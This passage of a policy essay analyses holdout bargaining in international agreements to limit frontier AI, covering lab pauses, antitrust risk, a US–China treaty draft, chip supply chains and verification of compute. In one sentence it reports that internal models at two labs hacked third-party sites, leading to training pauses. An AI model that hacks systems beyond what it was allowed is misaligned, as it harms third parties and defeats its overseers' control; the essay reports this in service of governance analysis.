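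Sincere objection seems to explain most of this. A state that wants a free hand to build these weapons loses by a treaty that restricts them, so its objection is sincere even if it is not candid about its reasons. Russia has also been consistent. It voted against UN General Assembly resolutions on the subject in both 2023 and 2024, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024). It had no veto there and could gain nothing by bluffing. Both countries asked for a weaker text, and neither is known to have asked for money, technology or a favor on another issue.

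Their tactics still relied partly on their position in the talks. Changes proposed in the last hours of a three-year process leave the other parties little time to do anything but accept them. Both countries also praised the CCW as the best place for the talks, and in 2025 Russia called it counterproductive to move them to other international forums, including the UN. Neither country would have a veto in the General Assembly, the obvious alternative.

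### What can four famous cases show?

People remember these four cases because somebody held out, but many other parties consented promptly. Any of NATO's 30 members could have blocked Sweden's accession, and 28 approved it within five months. Of the 44 states on the test-ban list, 36 ratified at some point, although each could have demanded something in return. Japan was almost as necessary to Kyoto as Russia was, and it ratified more than two years earlier, after winning its own generous forest cap. Judging by Turkey and Russia alone would therefore greatly overstate how much obstruction vetoes usually produce.

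The sample may also mislead in the other direction. Diplomats sometimes drop a proposal before drafting a treaty because they expect one government to refuse, and this leaves no record of a holdout. Other holdouts may have settled for a change in the text or a promise of aid before anyone outside the talks knew that they objected. Four cases can show that a holdout can extract a concession on unrelated business, as Turkey did, but not how often this happens or what the average holdout gets.

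These cases are also poor tests of the theory about the last party, because each had more than one holdout. Geneva had at least two. If Russia had accepted the word "negotiate" at two in the morning, the United States could still have refused it. Because Russia objected, Washington never had to show whether it would. A concession that satisfied only one of them would not have secured an agreement. The same is true of the test-ban treaty, which has nine holdouts.

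Only Russia after 2002 and Hungary in early 2024 were the last party whose consent was needed. Russia obtained a trade deal, but with a partner that wanted one anyway, and it had obtained its larger forest cap before it became the last holdout. Hungary obtained the chance to buy four aircraft. Nobody has measured the surplus in either case, but it is hard to believe that either state obtained half of it. The other states were not exposed in the way a land buyer is, because those that had ratified Kyoto were not yet bound by it, and NATO had already admitted Finland by 2024.

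## Which AI agreements would need everyone, and who could hold out?

No treaty limiting frontier AI is open for signature, but existing proposals give a fair idea of who could hold out. They range from a pause among the leading developers, through a deal between the United States and China, to a worldwide limit, and quite different sets of parties would have to agree to each.

### A pause among the leading developers

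In June 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, argued in *When AI builds itself* that the world should have the option of slowing AI development before AI systems design and build their own successors. Anthropic expects that it would slow or pause if there were a way to check on other companies and those "at or near the frontier also did so in a verifiable manner".

The expectation is weaker than a promise, and its conditions are hard to meet. Well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic could pause alone immediately, but it thinks this would mostly change which company leads.

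These terms make every developer "at or near the frontier" a required party, but the essay doesn't define the phrase. Only a few companies have a veto if it means within three months of the best model, but extending it to a year adds several that might welcome a chance to catch up.

Anthropic's condition could be sincere or a bargaining position. The company has held the same view in its safety policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment to pause and argued that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them. But a conditional offer requires nothing of the company until somebody meets the condition, and Fortune (2026) noted that the call for a pause came as Anthropic, valued at almost $1 trillion, prepared to go public.

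Developers have paused alone for short periods. The Center for American Progress reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped training new models in July, after disclosing that internal models had hacked third-party sites, and largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards. OpenAI again had some training on hold in late August, according to The Rundown AI. So the fear of falling behind doesn't prevent every unilateral pause, but pausing for a few weeks to fix its own safeguards sets a company back much less than an open-ended halt would.

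OpenAI's public position is close to Anthropic's. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that days after the essay appeared, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called for an international organization that could coordinate a slowdown. They put more weight on a new institution, while Anthropic made an offer about its own conduct. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026) reports that in September Pachocki went further and wanted voluntary slowdowns to become "commonplace" until the industry has safety standards. But OpenAI's position is conditional too, because The Rundown AI notes that its safety framework lets it adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections.

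Many of the companies' staff want the US government to take the lead. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives who think they can't safely slow down alone and are urging governments and rivals to impose restraint on everyone.

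Some critics think the plan asks for too many consents. The Council on Foreign Relations published a reply that calls it an "extremely complex process of AI arms control" and argues that the race can't slow down. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whose post Willison (2026) quotes, suggested a rule that binds only one company. The developer with the best model would promise not to use it for frontier research but would give everyone else access to it. The frontier would then stand still "by definition", Howard argued. (Howard doesn't want a slowdown, and was pointing out what a company that does want one could do by itself.)

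Howard's rule would soon need the consent of more than one developer. The second-best developer could use the leader's model to build a better one and take the lead. The rule would then have to bind the new leader, and after that whoever overtook it. Every developer capable of taking the lead would therefore have to accept the rule in advance. These are nearly the same companies that Anthropic's offer requires.

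### The antitrust problem

Even if all the developers were willing to pause, American law might stop them from agreeing to do so. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually treat a deal to limit output as illegal in itself, whatever its purpose. A pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

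Safety may not be a defense under antitrust law. An engineers' association once argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous construction, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the Sherman Act's basic policy. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to the public. But a company's lawyers must consider years of litigation, damages of three times the harm, and state attorneys general who need not follow federal enforcement policy.

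The risk depends on the design. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett describe four versions of a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The table lists the consents each version needs and Felstead's view of its legal risk.

| Version | Antitrust risk | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Nobody's, but nobody has to pause |
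| Developers agree to pause together | High | Every developer whose absence would make the others refuse |
| Each developer contracts with a shared auditor, who triggers the pauses | Lower, but it still works like a joint restraint | The same developers |
| A law requires tests and pauses | Largely disappears | The legislature's |

The features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments and penalties for leaving, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. A developer that doesn't want to pause can therefore cite legal risk as a respectable reason to refuse, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is the real reason. The Center for American Progress reports that Anthropic later called for a "lawful" mechanism for coordinated pacing.

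Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution but the least likely to come soon. New guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could help in the meantime. A statute would remove individual American developers' vetoes by binding them whether or not they agreed. However, it would make Congress a required party, and it wouldn't stop a developer in China.

### A deal led by two states

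In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, the two governments that could bind most frontier developers. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation. The coalition would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer, and keep any group of more than 16 top-end chips (16 were worth about $500,000 in total in 2025) in a monitored facility.

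The two leading states, the United States and China, are both required parties. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* disputes the hope of some in Washington that export controls will keep China behind for good, arguing that China has the engineers it needs and that the United States can't keep computing power from it indefinitely.

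The agreement would be governed by an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changing the agreement, so that it can adapt quickly. While the council had only two members, each could veto a decision even under majority rule, but no other country could. The test-ban treaty, by contrast, gave each of 44 states a veto over its entry into force.

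In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, a small council keeps decision costs low, and the states without a seat bear the external costs. The council could lower a threshold and shut down a research program in a country that had no vote. A state with something the council needs could therefore ask for a seat as a condition of joining. The draft allows for this, since Scher and colleagues expect that states with "specific leverage over AI development" may be added. If each new seat carries a veto, each new member could hold out the next time the thresholds need to change.

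An equal cap would also take more from the United States than from China, because the United States would give up its technological lead, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. An American refusal is therefore more likely than a Chinese one to be sincere, and an American demand for compensation would have some justification.

### A limit that covers everyone

Scher and colleagues don't think a deal between two states is enough. Without worldwide enforcement, they expect it to hold only until the next closest developer catches up, probably within a couple of years. Because a single project could endanger everyone, an agreement lasts only until the fastest outsider can build a superintelligence.

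An example shows how much each state's consent is worth on this view. Suppose state A would build a dangerous system in 2 years, state B in 2.5 years and state C in 4 years, and nobody else could build one in less than 10 years. If all three stop, they delay the danger by at least 8 years, from year 2 to year 10 or later.

| Who stays out | When the danger arrives | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Year 10 | 8 years |
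| C | Year 4 | 2 years |
| B | Year 2.5 | 6 months |
| A | Year 2 | None |

Without A, stopping achieves nothing. C is far behind, but 6 of the 8 years of delay depend on it, so if it were the last to agree, it could ask for nearly as much as A could in that position. C is a required party only if A and B think a 2-year delay isn't worth stopping for. If they would go ahead for 2 years, C can demand something in return for the other 6 but can't block the agreement.

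The example assumes that outsiders keep the same pace whatever the leaders do. C might slow down if it relies on copying A's methods or buying B's chips, which would reduce its leverage. It might speed up if A's researchers moved to C to continue their work.

### What makes a state hard to do without

The ability to reach the frontier alone is the most obvious source of leverage, and today the United States and China have much more of it than anyone else. Other states matter because they sell what advanced AI chips depend on. The chips depend on Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese fabrication, and light-sensitive chemicals for printing circuits, most of which come from Japanese firms. They also need high-bandwidth memory, almost all of which comes from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron.

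A project outside the agreement needs every one of these inputs to make the chips, so the coalition can stop it by cutting off just one. Any supplier that kept selling to the project could do damage, but if the Netherlands refused to join, Japan's refusal to sell could still stop the project. As long as this is true, the coalition can substitute one supplier for another, and none of them can demand very much for joining.

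This protection weakens as outsiders learn to make some of the inputs themselves, which China has been trying to do. It also covers only new chips, not those already sold. Taiwan is harder to replace than the others because a coalition that wants to count new processors needs records from the factories that make them.

China regards Taiwan as a province and would object to a treaty that named it as a party. One precedent for getting around this is that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities, although Taiwan is not a member.

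The suppliers have agreed to American requests before. After the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls within a year. They might be less willing to accept a treaty that shrank the whole market for their products than one that cut off a single customer.

A developer that can't train at home needs only one country that will let it build a data center, so the coalition needs every possible host to refuse. The United Arab Emirates has cheap energy, plenty of capital and a very large AI campus under construction, and several other states could offer something similar. But these states lack their own supply of chips. If the coalition controls where chips go, it can do without the consent of most hosts, but it still needs the consent of any host that already has enough chips for a dangerous training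 run.

| Possible holdout | Why the others may need it | What limits its leverage |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Leading developers and chip designers | It shares the danger if talks fail |
| China | Closest rival, with a growing chip industry | It shares the danger, and still trails in chips |
| Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | Essential inputs for advanced chips | Another supplier can cut the outsider off |
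| Taiwan | Makes almost all advanced AI processors | Reliance on the United States for its defense |
| Hosts such as the United Arab Emirates | A place to move banned training | Reliance on imported chips |
| Leading developers | A voluntary pause needs each of them | Their governments can bind them by law |

### Why the list gets longer

Scher and colleagues point out that as algorithms and data improve, the same amount of computation rapidly yields more capable models. Suppose a dangerous training run costs $10 billion today and the price falls by two thirds every year. After four years it would cost about $120 million, and the number of governments and companies able to pay for it would have grown from only a few to dozens.

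Suppose that, in the example with A, B and C, cheaper training lets five more states reach the danger point in year 5 instead of year 10. An agreement among the original three now gains only 3 years. To regain the other 5 years, they need all five newcomers to join, and if any one refuses, those 5 years are lost. This is the same problem as with Shavell's landowners, except that the number of parties who must agree grows every year.

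Better algorithms would also make a fixed limit of 10²⁴ operations too loose. At the same rate of progress, a run of that size after four years would achieve what took about 8 × 10²⁵ operations at the start. The council would have to keep lowering the limit, which is a good reason to keep the council small. The draft's restrictions on research are meant to slow algorithmic progress, but they can't start until the agreement does. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait, the more likely chips are to spread and supply chain bottlenecks are to loosen.

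### Where the talks between Washington and Beijing stand

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have met three times this year, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). They haven't agreed on any limit on AI development.

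At their September summit, the U.S. and China agreed to an official dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. It isn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). During the summit, Xi spoke of keeping AI "always under human control". Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took as opposition to new guardrails.

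Xi and Trump took much the same positions in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's security risks and that Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for cooperation. Trump also said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he accepted that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Both countries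 can follow that principle without slowing their AI development.

### Refusing, or naming a price?

A strategic holdout has terms it would accept, and Trump hasn't offered any. Berkowitz reports that Trump has said the main thing in the AI race is to beat China, and someone who believes that expects to do well without an agreement. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* says that his administration's AI Action Plan treats attempts at international governance as "anti-American" and that he has received financial support from technology executives who don't want regulation. The United States took a similar position on autonomous weapons in Geneva.

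Trump's refusal seems sincere, based on an expectation that he will do well without an agreement. Offering a little more trade wouldn't change his mind, because the offer would have to be worth at least as much to him as winning. A serious accident, or evidence that the American lead can't last, might do more by changing what he expects to happen without an agreement. However, in Shenzhen he objected to global regulation, and he has accepted bilateral arrangements with China, so there is some room for a deal between the two states. Nothing he has agreed to so far restricts American developers.

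China's position is harder to read. Xi has asked for shared rules, and China would lose less from a cap than the United States would. But China risks little by supporting limits in general terms while the other required party refuses them, and Beijing hasn't said which limits it would accept on its own developers. It also has an obvious concession to demand, an end to the American controls on chip exports that it has long opposed. New curbs were straining relations again in November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). If Beijing agreed to a text and then refused to sign until Washington lifted the controls, it would be a strategic holdout, as Turkey was over its fighter aircraft. It might also have an honest reason to refuse, since a state that accepts a cap while its rival keeps the better chips could fall further behind if the agreement collapsed.

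## What could a holdout demand in talks on AI verification, and would its threat be believed?

An agreement to limit AI would need a *verification regime*, meaning the inspections, monitoring and technical checks that parties use to confirm that the others are complying. To join, a state would have to let its rivals look inside some of its most valuable facilities, so it could have many reasons to refuse and many things to ask for in return. Nobody has negotiated such a regime yet. The United States and China can hold the dialogue they agreed to in September without opening any data centers to inspection.

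### What verification requires of a party

Inspectors have to know where the chips are before they can check how anyone uses them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech method that states could start using immediately. Each state declares its AI chips, and foreign inspectors visit the data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. In a high-tech version, chips would report their own location by answering signals from servers around the world. That would spare the owner the visits, but an owner who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its answers.

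The parties must then confirm that nobody is using the declared chips for a forbidden training run. A data center could keep a log of its work to show that its chips had too little time left over for such a run. Verifiers would check that the log was accurate by re-running samples of the work in a facility that both sides trusted not to leak the code. The parties could also limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside, which would be fast enough to answer users' questions but too slow to join a large training run.

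In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose special monitoring hardware inside data centers and a data center that both sides have verified and can use for confidential checks. They think states can't yet verify rules on data center computing but could after about five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart point out that more access can often replace missing technology. So the sooner an agreement starts, the more it has to depend on inspectors visiting sites in person.

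Inspections can also become much more demanding. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now but cites auditing experts who think the strictest version, with short-notice visits and destructive tests on sample chips, is not yet feasible. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers having inspectors review new training methods and training data. AI companies want to keep these secret more than almost anything else, and the reviews would still miss undeclared data centers.

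### What a holdout could ask for

States have haggled over inspections before. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

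Governments haven't said what they would want in return for accepting AI inspections. The demands in the table are mostly inferences from what a party would lose by accepting verification and what the others could offer it. The exception is the last demand, more council seats for states with leverage over AI development, which the MIRI team's draft treaty already allows for.

| Likely demand | A sincere reason for it | Effect on the agreement |
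|---|---|---|
| Fewer or weaker inspections | Inspectors could learn secrets | Cheating becomes harder to detect |
| Exemptions for military sites | Armed forces can't reveal what they compute | Forbidden training could move to exempt sites |
| A higher computing limit | The limit would rule out useful systems | Dangerous systems could arrive sooner |
| Relief from export controls | The state would be far behind if the agreement failed | Inspectors have more chips to track |
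| Technology or chips | The state is giving up the chance to develop its own | The state could do more alone if it left |
| A seat on the governing body | The state must live with the body's decisions | Another party may be able to block changes |

A holdout could easily defend a demand for a military exemption. Harack and colleagues expect rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to verify even after five years of work, because the devices are mobile and their uses are secret. States might reasonably leave weapons out of an agreement on training. But an exemption for military data centers would be much wider, because a state could call almost any site military. Daley notes that the same cluster of chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs.

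China seems most likely to demand relief from export controls. The Chinese and US governments discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). That makes a link between AI and trade plausible, though it doesn't show that China has asked for one. Washington could also allow more chip sales to China on the condition that inspectors could see where the chips went. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that checks on exported chips could serve as a trial for those an AI agreement would need.

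Some of these demands would harm the agreement more than others. Tariff relief would mostly move part of the surplus from one state to another. Weaker inspections would shrink the surplus, which would also hurt the holdout if it worried about what its rivals might build. A holdout that only wants a larger share should therefore prefer to ask for something other than weaker inspections. One that insists on them probably has secrets to protect or wants room to cheat, and the other parties may not be able to tell which.

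A holdout can also complain that inspections are too weak. During the test-ban talks, opponents of a ban stressed that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This could work, but how well depended on the geology and on whether the country could hide the digging. Daley expects similar disputes over what size of secret training run inspectors must be able to detect, and warns that some objections will be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements". Stricter inspections would address the complaint but also give other states a better reason to refuse.

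### Who opens its data centers first?

A state that opens its data centers before the last party has signed is exposed to larger demands from that party, as is a state that dismantles equipment early. Suppose two states each gain 10 if a third joins, but each must first spend 5 on opening its data centers. Before they spend anything, they would together concede at most 10 to the third state. Afterwards, they would concede up to 20, because they can't recover what they spent.

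Suppose they expect to concede half of the maximum. If they settle terms before opening their data centers, they concede 5 and keep 5 between them. If they open the data centers first, they concede 10 after already spending 10, which leaves nothing of their total benefit of 20.

A state can't take back what its rivals learn from inspections, whereas a buyer of land can resell a plot or insist on a right to cancel. Daley lists what a monitor might find out while checking a training run, including how quickly a state can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which facilities do national security work. Rivals could also store the data and learn more from it later, with better AI. A clause that cancels the agreement if the third state refuses would end the inspections, but rivals would keep the information they had already gathered.

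The talks themselves can reveal sensitive information. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former officials see AI safety talks as a way to learn about Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing presumably hopes to learn similar things about Washington.

### Why the least worried party gets the largest payment

Unlike a landowner who refuses to sell and keeps her land, a state that refuses an AI agreement still faces the danger the agreement was meant to reduce. What it can demand for its consent therefore depends partly on how much it would lose by refusing.

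Treat the other parties as a single side that gains 10 in total from an agreement, and let *g* be what the holdout gains from it before any payment. The surplus is 10 + *g*. If the two sides split it equally, each ends up with (10 + *g*)/2. The holdout already gets *g* from the agreement itself, so the others must pay it the difference:

(10 + *g*)/2 − *g* = (10 − *g*)/2

| Holdout's own gain (*g*) | Payment to the holdout | What each side gains overall |
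|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| −2 | 6 | 4 |
| −10 | 10 | 0 |

If *g* is below −10, the holdout would lose more than the others gain, so there is no deal to make. If *g* is above 10, the holdout is more worried than the others and would have to pay them.

The least worried holdout gets the largest payment but not the largest overall gain. A state does best if it has a lot to gain from the agreement but appears to have little. Suppose a state that would gain 10 persuades the others that it would gain only 2. It collects a payment of 4 and ends up with 14 instead of 10. If the bluff makes the talks collapse, the state gets nothing, so bluffing raises its average gain only if the chance of that is below about 29 percent.

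This gives states another reason not to open their data centers first. A holdout might learn things there that would help it compete if the talks failed, so it would have less to lose by refusing. If its gain from an agreement fell from 2 to 0, the payment it received would rise from 4 to 5.

Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017) tested how unequal disagreement payoffs affect bargaining (*Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*). Students in Bilbao divided 100 tokens in groups of three. After each failed proposal, the talks had a one-in-three chance of ending, in which case each player got a fixed number of tokens, their disagreement payoff. Everyone in the group knew these payoffs in advance. Theory predicts that under unanimity each player will get their disagreement payoff plus a third of the surplus. The table shows the average results for the groups with unequal disagreement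 payoffs.

| Disagreement payoffs in the group | Player's own disagreement payoff | Predicted under unanimity | Actual under unanimity | Actual under majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 20 and 40 | 0 | 13.3 | 12.5 | 32.5 |
| 0, 20 and 40 | 20 | 33.3 | 27.0 | 32.4 |
| 0, 20 and 40 | 40 | 53.3 | 44.2 | 30.4 |
| 0, 0 and 60 | 0 | 13.3 | 12.3 | 33.1 |
| 0, 0 and 60 | 60 | 73.3 | 58.7 | 28.5 |

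Under unanimity, the players with the highest disagreement payoffs, who had the least to fear from failure, got the most tokens, as predicted. Under majority rule this advantage disappeared, because the others could leave out a player who required a large share. But the players with the least to fear also gained the least over their disagreement payoffs, and those with a disagreement payoff of 60 got slightly less than 60 on average. The other players were reluctant to give them more and offered them an average of 51, which they could reasonably refuse. The equal-split formula may therefore overstate what a holdout with little to fear would get.

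The attempt to get more made first proposals fail more often under unanimity. Only 30 to 38 percent passed when disagreement payoffs were unequal, compared with 46 percent when all three players had disagreement payoffs of 20. Under majority rule, 77 to 79 percent passed in every case.

Players in this experiment couldn't bluff about their disagreement payoffs, because the others could see them. Miller and colleagues suspected that unanimity would encourage players to act tough if they could hide these payoffs, and Piazolo and Vanberg later showed this in a model where the payoffs are secret. In AI talks, a holdout's disagreement payoff would depend on how likely its leaders think a catastrophe is and how well they expect to do in a race. Other governments can't observe either belief directly, so a holdout could easily understate its worry.

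A party with extreme preferences also has a large influence on terms that the parties can't easily offset with payments. *Bargaining over Randomly Generated Offers* (Compte and Jehiel, 2004) models parties who receive random proposals until all of them accept one. When the proposals differ along a single scale, such as a computing limit or a number of inspections, and the parties are very patient, only the two with the most extreme preferences determine the result.

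Suppose four states ideally want 2, 10, 11 and 12 inspections a year. Each likes a number less the further it is from its ideal, but prefers any of these numbers to no agreement. If all four must agree, they settle on about 7, halfway between 2 and 12, although three of them want at least 10. If the most reluctant state wanted no inspections, the result would be about 6. If only three of the four had to agree, the two middle states would decide, and the result would be about 10.5. Compte and Jehiel (2010), in *Bargaining and Majority Rules*, confirm that at most two members determine the outcome on such an issue, whatever the majority rule.

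### Is the threat to refuse a bluff?

There is a good argument for ignoring a holdout's threat. Finke assumes that the main risks from AI development threaten all of humanity, including the people of states that don't build AI. If that is right, a state that blocks an agreement endangers itself too. Suppose it expects to gain 1,000 from the agreement, because it believes the alternative is a catastrophe, and can win at most a trade concession worth 4 by bluffing. If the bluff makes the talks even half a percentage point more likely to collapse, the state's expected loss is 5, which is more than it could win. The other states could therefore refuse the concession and expect it to sign anyway.

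But the same danger makes the others' refusal hard to believe. If they also stand to lose 1,000, they would be reckless to risk the agreement over a concession worth 4. Shared danger makes both sides eager to settle, but it doesn't determine which side gives way. A government that has promised its voters not to sign without a concession may be better placed than one that hasn't, as in Schelling's examples of precommitment.

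A threat to delay is also easier to believe than a threat never to sign, because a state might think that three more months of talks would add very little to the danger. When those months ended, it might ask for three more on the same grounds.

People also refuse offers when refusing hurts them. In Miller and colleagues' experiment, players who would get nothing if the talks failed sometimes cast the only vote against a proposal, and on average they lost substantially by doing so. The stakes were a few euros, so governments might be more careful, but the result is a reason not to assume that nobody would carry out a threat that hurts them.

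The most important reply is that a holdout may not believe in the danger. Daley notes that a state expecting a lasting advantage from its lead would have little reason to accept monitoring. Its gain from an agreement might be 2, or −2, even if its rivals thought it should be 1,000. Such a state isn't bluffing when it refuses. The argument from shared danger works against a government that only pretends not to expect a catastrophe, but not against one that is sincerely unworried, even if it is wrong.

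The other parties could look at how the holdout treats its own AI developers for evidence of what it believes about the risks. A government that told its rivals AI was safe while restricting its own developers would probably be understating its worry. If it left them alone, it might be sincere, or it might only be unwilling to slow them down while others continued.

### Who loses from delay?

Bargaining power also depends on how much each party loses by waiting. In Compte and Jehiel's model, when the parties are very patient and can divide the surplus freely, each party's share is inversely proportional to its loss per round of delay. If one state loses half as much per round as each of two others, it gets half of the surplus and they get a quarter each.

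In this model, even patient parties lose a substantial share of the surplus by waiting. If a deal among four parties loses only one ten-thousandth of its value each round, waiting for a proposal that all four accept still destroys about a tenth of the surplus.

In AI talks, the leading state might be the most patient, because its position is comfortable while the talks continue. A state catching up might also prefer to wait, since it could negotiate later from a stronger position. Waiting could be a mistake for both, because if capabilities grow quickly, a few months of delay might bring them close to the danger they were negotiating about.

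Delay also makes an agreement harder to verify. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide verification into monitoring known facilities, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous training needs less computing power, because smaller sites are harder to find. Satellites can reliably detect a data center that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones.

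Many chips are already hard to locate. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It matched only 15 percent of the total to specific facilities, though it looked only for large sites. Once states track all new chips, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins. Every month before tracking starts adds chips they might have to find.

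Harack and colleagues estimate that monitoring hardware that doesn't exist today could be ready in a few years, which is a reason to wait. But governments can develop this hardware and register new chips while they negotiate. A holdout that agreed to those steps would do much less damage by delaying than one that also blocked them.

### Leverage after signing

A party keeps its holdout power after signing if it can later threaten to leave. Suppose the two states that each gain 10 receive this benefit evenly over five years. After one year, each still expects 8. The third state could then threaten to withdraw unless they conceded more, and together they would concede up to 16 to keep it in, even if they had already made concessions to get its signature.

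Most of the arms control treaties that Finke reviews let a member withdraw after giving notice, often if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. For an agreement to limit AI, Finke recommends a notice period of four months, about as long as the fastest frontier data center so far took to build. If a state outside the agreement began to catch up, the members would have time to respond. The notice period would also give four months of bargaining time to a member that was only threatening to leave.

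North Korea used its right to withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in this way, whatever its original intention. It gave notice in 1993 but reversed the decision before the notice period ended. In 1994 the United States promised to arrange two nuclear power reactors and supply fuel oil in return for a freeze on North Korea's plutonium program. North Korea withdrew in 2003 anyway, and has since built nuclear weapons.

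An agreement without a right to withdraw would reduce this leverage, but fewer states might sign it. Governments' views of AI may change quickly, and Finke expects them to want the option to leave if that happens. Finke wouldn't recommend a right to withdraw if no outside state could catch up.

An expiry date gives members another chance to hold out. Finke proposes an agreement that lasts five years, after which the members either accept conditions for relaxing the limits, extend the agreement by two years or let it end. If every member has to accept the extension, each can ask for something in return. Finke suggests that the members could instead name a smaller group whose consent would be enough.

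The reward a state received for signing can also make its later threats to leave more believable. Suppose the others persuaded a holdout to join by giving it advanced chips, which it could still use if it left. Its gain from staying might then fall from 2 to −2, and the payment needed to keep it would rise from 4 to 6 under the equal-split formula.

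## How can an agreement be written so that being last pays less?

A treaty's text sets when obligations begin, how many signatures are enough, and whether the terms stay negotiable until the last party signs. Each of these affects how much that party can demand for signing, though the text can't change which states are able to build dangerous AI.

### Starting at the same time

A contingent agreement is the most direct remedy for exposure. In Miceli and Segerson's model, letting the buyer cancel earlier purchases brought the last owner's price down to the first owner's.

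Contingent deals have also performed about as well as compulsion in an experiment. *Land Assembly without Eminent Domain* (DeSantis, McCarter and Winn, 2018) describes a study by Kitchens and Roomets in which a buyer negotiated with four sellers in turn. In one version, any seller who walked away cancelled all the earlier sales. In the other, sales were final, but the buyer could pay a fee to force a seller to sell. Total gains from trade differed by only 1.5 percent between the two versions.

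Besides delaying everyone's obligations, a verification regime has to make disclosure simultaneous, because a state can't take back what its rivals learn from an inspection. Each state could keep a secret list of its data centers and chips and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code computed from the list and some random text. The code reveals nothing about the list but would no longer match if anyone changed an entry. Once every required state had published its fingerprint, they would all release their lists at the same hour, so no state could adjust its own list after reading the others'.

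The fingerprint proves only that a list hasn't changed, not that it is true, and a state could still read the others' lists and then refuse to release its own. Disclosing in stages would limit that loss. If each state opened one data center at a time, a state that stopped would have seen at most one more site than it had shown. Buchanan and Tullock's traders protect themselves in much the same way by exchanging their coconuts and apples in small steps.

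The drawback of a contingent agreement is that naming the required states gives each one a veto until it ratifies. The test-ban treaty still lacks ratification by nine of the 44 states on its list. In AI, the list would also go out of date quickly. A state that matters today because it hosts many chips might not matter in five years, but it would keep its veto.

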